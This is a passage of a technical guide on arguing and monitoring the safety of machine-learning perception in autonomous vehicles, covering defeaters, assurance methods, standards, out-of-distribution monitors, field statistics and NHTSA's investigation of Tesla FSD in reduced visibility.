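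Suppose that after the test in Vitória, an operator logs 20 further approaches, also drawn at random from the timetable, and the system misreads four of them. If its true rate of correct readings were 95%, it would misread four or more of 20 only about 1.6% of the time. The log is a rebutting defeater, so the developers have to find a mistake in it, improve the sensor or lower the rate they claim.

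Suppose an auditor discovers that a technician cleaned the windscreen before every test approach, which nobody will do in service. The 59 successes then no longer support the claimed rate for the vehicle as people will use it. This doesn't show that the rate is below 95%, because the sensor may work just as well behind a dusty windscreen. Resolving this undercutting defeater requires tests with a dirty windscreen or a cleaning rule that the operator will follow.

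People who have worked on a sensor for years are poorly placed to think of such doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues collected many of their doubts at workshops with outside experts. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping answered defeaters in the safety case, hidden if necessary, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

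### Answering five common doubts

The Adelard report lists dozens of defeaters with possible remedies. For a claim about a sensor, developers usually have to choose between collecting more evidence, narrowing the claim, and restricting where or when the vehicle operates.

| Doubt | Usual answer | Example for the traffic-light claim |
|---|---|---|
| The trials miss edge cases | More evidence, aimed at those cases | Test with the sun low behind the signal |
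| The metric fails to measure safety | A narrower claim | Claim a rate per image until somebody has counted approaches |
| The simulation lacks fidelity | A narrower claim | Claim only that simulated rain revealed certain failures |
| The guard and the sensor share a cause of failure | An operating restriction, if redesign cannot remove the cause | Stop the service in fog |
| The data shift over time | An operating restriction | Let the claim expire on a set date or when the city changes its signals |

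More random tests are an inefficient way to address the first doubt. Suppose the sun blinds the camera on one approach in 500, and the sensor fails every time this happens. A random test of 299 approaches has a 55% chance of including none of these failures. The sensor could also still satisfy a claim of 99%, because the failures raise its miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The edge case therefore needs its own claim and tests. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest choosing cases from known incidents and checking which difficult cases the existing tests left out. If the developers can't test a case safely, they have to keep the vehicle away from it.

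If the metric is the wrong one, the developers can keep the old figure as a measured claim, but the safety case needs either a new count or an argument that links the metric to the hazard. If the simulator is poor, Bloomfield and colleagues propose using several simulations of different fidelity and running real trials on the points where they lack fidelity.

When the guard and the sensor can fail from the same cause, redesign should come first, because testing can measure how often they fail together but does not make those failures rarer. A restriction works only if the operator can detect the cause. A weather station can detect fog, for example, but no instrument can detect that a pedestrian's clothing is missing from the training data of both channels. In that case, the developers have to collect new data and test again, or claim less for the combination.

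A test cannot provide evidence about next year's signals, vehicles or clothes. The developers can give the claim an end date and list the changes that would end it sooner, such as a new camera or a new type of signal.

### What three methods do with the remaining doubt

Some doubts remain after all this. The developers in Vitória might have 59 successes by day in dry weather and still wonder whether the dry season was unusually clear. Methods for writing safety arguments differ in how they treat such a doubt.

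*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from setting the scope to deploying the trained model. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. The top claim is that the learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The template states the assumption that the system's safety process identified those requirements correctly, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support. The developers in Vitória would record the doubt about the weather as an explicit uncertainty and might go back and collect more data.

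AMLAS gives developers a clear order of work, but an assessor can find it hard to judge when a doubt is small enough. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem that other researchers met in applying AMLAS. A claim of "sufficient" safety is divided into claims of sufficiently good training data and a sufficiently correct model, but how good the data must be depends on the model, so the assessor can't judge the two claims separately.

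Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, sets a stricter rule for when a safety case is finished. At each step, the subclaims must together guarantee the claim above them, and the developers must be unable to think of new information that would change their judgement. They must also refute every defeater or have someone accept it as a residual risk. The doubt about the clear season would challenge the side claim that the approaches represent the service. The developers could refute it with weather records or ask the person responsible for the vehicle to accept it.

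This rule makes it hard to leave a doubt in a footnote. But anyone can imagine information that would change a judgement about a learned sensor, such as a new kind of signal or an unusual reflection, so the list of accepted residual risks will be long. The quality of that list depends on who accepts the risks and why.

In a seminar for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Simon Burton of the University of York argues that established standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of cars, assume that engineers can design deterministic behaviour and check it against an explicit specification. Learned components break that assumption, which leaves gaps in the safety argument that engineers must manage as uncertainty. In an earlier paper, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Benjamin Herd look for these gaps in the stated context,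 the evidence and the inferences between them. The clear season would be a gap in the context, because the developers do not know how well their description matches the service. Burton and Herd expect developers to keep reducing such uncertainties after deployment.

The three methods are compatible. A team could use the AMLAS stages to organise its work, Burton and Herd's categories to search for doubts, and the Assurance 2.0 rule to decide when the argument is finished.

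### Whether to turn doubt into a number

Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in a safety claim as a subjective probability, so an assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. They also describe conservative ways to combine the doubts in an argument. The simplest is to add them, which gives a worst case even if the doubts are related.

Suppose an assessor accepts a 5% doubt from the sampling in Vitória and adds 2% for each of the four side claims. The total doubt is 13%, so confidence is at least 87%. If the assessor is only 80% sure of one side claim, that the test approaches represent the service, the total doubt rises to 31% and the lower bound on confidence drops to 69%. More test approaches could remove at most five of those 31 points, so the developers should work on that side claim first.

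The main argument for quantifying doubts is that small ones accumulate. Bloomfield and colleagues note that assessors often work qualitatively, answering each defeater until they judge it insignificant. If an assessor sets aside 20 doubts that each still have a 1% chance of being serious, together they could reduce confidence by 20 percentage points, which the assessor won't notice without adding them up.

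However, many of the numbers are guesses. City records might show how often a map goes out of date, but nobody can count the edge cases that everyone has overlooked. Adding the two doubts gives a total that looks more exact than the weaker estimate. A team under pressure could also reach a target by lowering each guess a little. And a developer can see what to do next from a written doubt such as "no test with the sun behind the signal", but not from "2%". Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence from such doubts "very much a research topic".

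Burton and Herd conclude that a sound argument combines qualitative reasoning with quantitative evidence. For a sensor claim, this suggests using the sum as a check and still describing the doubts in words. If the sum is too high even with generous guesses, the claim is too strong. If it is low, the assessor still has to ask where each guess came from. The sum should never replace the sampling confidence in the claim.

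### What a miss means for the vehicle

The same detection rate can be acceptable for one task and far too low for another. Suppose a shuttle passes 200 traffic lights a day and fails to read 5% of them. If its map shows where the lights are, it can treat each of the ten unread lights as red. Some will be red anyway, and the rest will cause unnecessary stops, which annoy passengers and carry a small risk of a rear-end collision.

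Now suppose that two pedestrians a day step into the shuttle's path and stay there. With the same 5% miss rate, the shuttle fails to detect one every ten days and hits that person if nothing else triggers the brakes. To limit this to one pedestrian in ten years, the shuttle could miss no more than about one in 7,300, which means a detection rate of about 99.986%.

The low detection rate for traffic lights is tolerable only if the map shows the light, the software recognises that it has no reading, and the car slows down gently enough not to cause another accident. The safety case should include these supporting claims next to the detection rate, because otherwise somebody may later reuse the 95% for a vehicle without a map. These claims don't protect against a red light read as green, so that error needs a separate claim with a much lower limit.

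Hawkins and colleagues make this connection before they choose any machine-learning metric. In their example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The developers derive such a requirement from the vehicle's hazards and may relax the requirement on the learned component if another part provides a backup. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach in aviation, where the American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

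### What the standards and the law require

In ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, the safety case is a central product of development. According to Wolny and colleagues, the specification describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product and focuses on road vehicles. It is meant to ensure that the case is reasonably complete and well formed, so a developer can use UL 4600 to assess a case built with ISO/PAS 8800.

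*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes UL 4600 as a set of best practices that prompts engineers to consider particular topics. UL 4600 also calls for them to analyse how changes to the system affect the argument, and to plan monitoring with indicators that show when a claim may be false. Both tasks are difficult when a claim's version or environment slot is empty. But a developer can address every topic and still have a weak argument. Wolny and colleagues warn that following such guidance can hardly guarantee that an independent assessment body will accept the case.

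The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers of products such as industrial robots to assess the risks of their machinery and meet the regulation's safety requirements. Wolny and colleagues do not describe any duty to present this work as a safety case, and they note that safety cases are still rare in machinery. They recommend safety cases because neither the regulation nor the EU's AI Act explains why meeting its requirements makes a machine safe.

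The regulation requires an independent body to assess some components, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Wolny and colleagues read this as covering only systems that keep learning in use, which would exclude a network that stays fixed after training. A fixed network that detects people near a circular saw may still need independent assessment as a protective device, particularly if no harmonised standard exists for it. Under the AI Act as it stood in 2025, a detector that needed this assessment would also count as a high-risk system, which brings further duties. A manufacturer therefore has to check the current standards and the current text of both laws before deciding which evidence the assessment body will expect.

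### Questions for the assessor

An assessor can begin by putting the claim into the sentence form and asking the developers to fill in every blank. The table lists further questions to ask, and signs that a claim is stronger than its evidence.

| Question | Sign of an overstated claim |
|---|---|
| How many separate demands did the testers run? | Thousands of images from a handful of approaches |
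| Which version and score threshold did they test? | A detection rate from one threshold and a precision from another |
| When did they set the pass mark? | A pass mark just below the measured result, with no reason for it |
| How did they calculate the confidence? | A percentage with no count of successes and failures |
| How did they choose the places and times? | The word "representative" with no sampling method |
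| What keeps the vehicle out of the excluded conditions? | An exclusion with no matching operating rule |
| What did the guard reject that was real? | Fewer false alarms, with no figure for extra misses |
| Who accepted each remaining doubt, and why? | A long list of answered defeaters that never changed the claim |
| What does the vehicle do after a miss? | One detection rate used for several different hazards |
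| What result would make the developers withdraw the claim? | No answer |

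## Checking in service that the claim still holds

A detection rate measured in dry daylight does not apply to a shuttle driving in a storm. The operator has to keep the shuttle within the environmental conditions named in the claim, or notice quickly when it has left them. The rate also needs rechecking, because streets, cameras and software change after the test.

### Limits that are easy to enforce and limits that are not

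Ordinary instruments can enforce some limits. For others, software has to work out from the sensor's own images that something is wrong.

| Limit | How the vehicle can check it | What the check can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Satellite position and a boundary on the map | Position errors between tall buildings |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Very little |
| Daylight | Height of the sun, from date, time and position | Tunnels and storm clouds, unless there is also a photocell |
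| Rain | Rain sensor on the windscreen | Heavier rain further along the road |
| Glare | Overexposed areas of the picture | Glare that hides only a small, distant object |
| Dirt on the lens | Parts of the picture that stay the same while the car moves | A thin, even film |
| Unfamiliar objects | Comparison with the training data | Objects that the detector treats as background |

Engineers can test the checks on place, speed, daylight and rain in the usual way, but each check needs a margin. If the claim holds up to 5 mm of rain per hour and the rain sensor can read 20% low, the vehicle has to stop at a reading of 4 mm per hour. If a car needs 39 metres to stop gently from 50 km/h, it has to start braking at least that distance plus its position error before it reaches the boundary.

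Developers can sometimes replace a difficult check with a cruder one that is easy to enforce. For example, they could calculate the sun's direction and keep the car off any street where the sun would be low and nearly straight ahead. This would reduce the hours of service and wouldn't prevent glare from wet roads, but it doesn't rely on the dazzled camera to detect the glare.

The vehicle also needs something safe to do when it reaches a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a failed train that stops and leaves service. A car that enters fog on a motorway has no equally simple option, since stopping in the lane is dangerous too. Its monitor therefore has to detect the fog early enough for the car to slow down and leave the road.

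### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that checks whether an input differs from the training data. In one common design, the developers store the internal numbers that the network calculates from each training image before it draws any boxes. In service, the OOD detector measures how far the numbers for a new image lie from the nearest stored ones, and it raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Other designs look for unusually low detection scores or for disagreement between several networks.

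A monitor can also specifically detect damaged or obscured images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes such a monitor for a YOLO detector. The monitor's scores for clean and degraded images separate more clearly as the degradation gets worse, so slight degradation is the hardest to recognise. A developer therefore has to find out whether the detector starts missing pedestrians before the monitor responds.

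An input-stability check makes small changes to the image and runs the detector again. The software might produce five copies, each a little brighter, darker or noisier, and treat a detection as unreliable if it appears in fewer than four of them. This can expose a detection that depends on a few accidental pixels. The check requires five extra runs of the network and can't reveal an error that persists across the copies. If the detector has never learned to recognise a wheelchair user, it will probably miss that person in all five.

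Guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the internal representation, which it describes as the missing one. The developers first identify the internal features that the network relies on to calculate its answer. If those features are absent for a new image, the monitor discards the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network's output looks certain. The monitor's reliability is limited by how well the developers have identified those features.

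### Reading the error rates of a monitor

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen abnormal input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC and average precision both cover every threshold, but a vehicle uses only one, so many papers also report the false alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor detects 95% of abnormal inputs. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains, a monitor that scored inputs at random would have a false alarm rate of about 95%, because it would have to raise an alarm on about 95% of all inputs to detect that share of the abnormal ones.

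*OOD-RL-Bench* compares monitors for software that learns by trial and error, using nine kinds of artificial anomaly. The monitor with the best AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate for only eight of the nine. The benchmark also measures how long each monitor takes to react, and advises developers to decide which of these properties matters most before choosing a monitor.

Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a passenger service. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but false alarms persist from one image to the next for the same reasons as misses, and waiting delays the response to true alarms.

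False alarms can far outnumber true ones when the condition being monitored is rare. Suppose the lens is dirty on ten of every 1,000 journeys, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 20% of the clean ones. Every 1,000 journeys will produce about 198 false alarms and nine or ten true ones, and the staff will soon stop cleaning the lens in response to alarms.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual measures, AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% detection, cannot show that an object detector ignored an unknown object altogether. If the detector draws no box around a fallen tree, a monitor that checks each box cannot flag the tree. The benchmark therefore counts how many unknown objects the system both locates and marks as unknown. Developers need that count for any claim about obstacles.

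### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that developers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong outputs. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a network usually gets even some of its training images wrong. The invented counts below illustrate this for a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly.

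| | Sensor right | Sensor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 870 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar image | 70 | 30 |

The monitor rejects all 100 unfamiliar images and no others, so its score on the usual OOD measures is perfect. But it misses half of the 60 errors, and 70% of its rejections are unnecessary. The rejection of the road worker in the SMIRK tests was apparently also unnecessary, since the detector had found him before the check rejected him. Guérin and colleagues found in their own experiments that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

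That argument is convincing where a safety case credits the monitor with catching errors. But a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images supports a different claim, that the vehicle is still in the conditions the testers sampled. Even if the sensor is right about 70 of 100 unfamiliar images, nobody knows that until someone labels them. Developers also can't measure how well a monitor catches errors in conditions they have never recorded. A safety case may need both kinds of monitor, with separate figures for each.

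### Why retraining calls for a new threshold

After retraining, the same image produces different internal numbers, so the old distances and the old threshold no longer apply. The problem is even clearer for networks with an extra output, which papers call learned confidence, that is trained to score how reliable each answer is.

In one method, the training program mixes the right answer into the network's own answer before marking it. The lower the reliability score c, the more of the right answer it mixes in. To stop the network from always producing a low score, the program adds a penalty for low scores, with a weight λ. If the network gives the right answer a probability p, the total penalty is

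−ln(c × p + 1 − c) − λ × ln c

and the score that makes it smallest is

c = λ / ((1 + λ) × (1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1

For p = 0.5, the best score is 0.18 if λ is 0.1 and 0.67 if λ is 0.5. The network's answer is equally good in both cases, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it when λ is 0.1 and accept it when λ is 0.5. After each retraining, the developers therefore have to choose the threshold again on labelled images that they did not use for training, then measure false alarms and misses on another labelled set.

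### Tesla's warnings in reduced visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, is investigating a monitor of this kind in cars on public roads. The cars use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs human supervision. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. At that stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions.

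By March 2026 NHTSA had alleged more specifically, in a 2026 document of the same title, that the system that should recognise a degraded camera view and warn the driver fails to do so. The document lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

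Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also claimed publicly that a technique called direct photon counting removes the effect of glare.

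On 18 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was upgrading the investigation to an engineering analysis, extending it to about 3.2 million vehicles and adding six recent incidents for study. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) put 24 requests to Tesla. Many of them cover what an assessor would want to know about any monitor:

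- the true and false positives and negatives of two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds
- how many training images showed fog, glare or dust
- which conditions the system cannot recognise
- the time from the first appearance of the obstruction to its recognition, and from there to the alert
- whether changes to reduce false braking led to more missed detections

The agency also asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It lists 15 public statements for Tesla to assess, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers are part of this system's response to poor visibility, so what they believe about its limits affects how safe it is.

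NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the individual crashes and the alerts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page, and nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

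NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, and a crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without the distance driven, which NHTSA has also requested. But the late alerts show that a claim about a monitor must include a deadline for the alert. A car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres in three seconds. If the driver needs that long to look up, understand the situation and act, an alert one second before impact counts as a miss, even if the log records a correct detection.

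### What changes end the old evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues give changes their own part of the safety argument, which claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making them is adequate. Correct deployment includes knowing which vehicles have which version. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the updated monitor or which cars had it, so it couldn't tell which crashes were evidence about the updated monitor.

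A change rarely makes all the old evidence worthless. The table shows what developers can usually keep.

| Change | What carries over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Recordings and labels that nobody used for training | Detection rate, false alarms, every threshold, every guard |
| New camera | The map, the list of junctions, tests of ordinary code | Detection rate on new recordings, and the monitors |
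| Changed map | Results at junctions where nothing changed | The altered junctions, with the new map |
| New road users, such as electric scooters | Rates for the road users already tested | A separate rate for the new ones |
| New season | Results from the same season last year, if the system and streets are unchanged | Conditions that the test did not include, such as snow or low sun |

Recordings provide weaker evidence when developers reuse them to choose between versions of the network. Suppose the developers replay the same 59 approaches with ten inadequate versions and release whichever one passes. Each version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as about 40%. The developers should set aside some recordings to test only the version they intend to release.

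Unlabelled recordings can also help. If the new version misses a light, either the old version missed it too or the new version has introduced the miss, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + rate of newly introduced misses

Suppose a test showed with 95% confidence that the old version misses at most 5% of lights. The developers run both versions on 10,000 logged approaches from the same service and find 40 on which the versions disagree. People need to check only those 40. If the new version missed a light that the old one detected on 12 of them, the true rate of such misses is at most about 0.19%, at 95% confidence. The new version then misses at most about 5.2% of lights, with 90% confidence because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. This works for a retrained network, but for a new camera the developers would first have to drive with both cameras to get matching recordings.

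### Testing the claim against field data

Changes that nobody announces will show up only in the results. Suppose the claim is that the sensor misses at most 1% of pedestrians. The operator selects 1,000 demands at random from the first months of service, and people check the recordings and find 18 misses. A sensor with a miss rate of exactly 1% would produce ten on average. The probability that it would produce 18 or more is

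sum over i from 18 to 1,000 of C(1,000, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(1,000−i) ≈ 1.4%

Chance could explain these data, but probably doesn't, so the operator should withdraw or narrow the claim. The data support only the claim that the miss rate is at most about 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

To narrow the claim, the developers look for what the misses have in common. Suppose 15 of the 18 misses occurred in 200 night demands and the other three in 800 daytime demands. The sensor missed 7.5% of pedestrians at night, so the operator should stop driving at night. Three misses in 800 would support the 1% claim for daytime, at 95% confidence. But the developers chose the split after seeing the results, so they should confirm the daytime rate on new demands.

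The operator should decide in advance how many misses will lead to action:

| Misses in 1,000 checked demands | What they mean for a claimed miss rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The field data alone support the claim at 95% confidence |
| 5 to 15 | The data neither support nor contradict the claim at that level |
| 16 or more | A sensor that meets the claim would do this less than 5% of the time |

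If the count falls in the middle row, the original test remains the evidence for the claim. This rule would also fairly often fail to detect a serious decline, because a sensor whose miss rate has doubled to 2% has about a 16% chance of producing fewer than 16 misses.

Repeated checks need a higher limit than a single check. If the operator checks 1,000 new demands every month and acts on 16 or more misses, a sensor with a miss rate of exactly 1% has about a 45% chance of reaching that limit at least once in a year. Raising the limit to 20 reduces that chance to below 5%. With the higher limit, the operator would detect a doubled miss rate only about half the time in any one month, but about nine times in ten within three months. These figures assume that demands are independent, so if ten of the misses come from one foggy morning, the operator should investigate the fog before recalculating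 the figures.

### Finding misses that nobody has labelled

A vehicle's log records what the sensor detected, so it has no entries for misses. Operators can find likely misses automatically in several ways, but each method overlooks some.

For traffic lights, the map shows where the sensor should have detected one. For pedestrians, software can trace a person back from the first detection through earlier images, which reveals late detections but not people the sensor never detected. A radar or LiDAR can reveal objects that the camera missed, unless both missed them for the same reason. A larger network that is too slow to run in the car can search the recordings overnight, but it may have been trained on similar images and miss the same objects. Sudden braking by the human driver can also indicate a missed detection, but only if the driver noticed the danger.

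Even crash counts can be incomplete. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

People therefore have to check some recordings that no automatic method has flagged. Suppose the operator logs 100,000 approaches, and the automatic methods flag 2,000. Reviewers check all 2,000 and find 600 real misses. They also check 1,000 approaches chosen at random from the other 98,000 and find no misses. At 95% confidence, the sensor missed at most about 0.3% of the unflagged approaches, or 293 of them. The total is then at most 893 misses, or 0.89% of all approaches, which is within a claim of 1%. If the reviewers had found one miss among the 1,000, the upper bound on the total would have risen to about 1.06%, and the operator would have had to review more recordings.

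Reviewing 3,000 approaches chosen at random would have given about the same limit. The automatic methods are worth having because they find 600 misses to study, whereas the random sample would have contained about 18.
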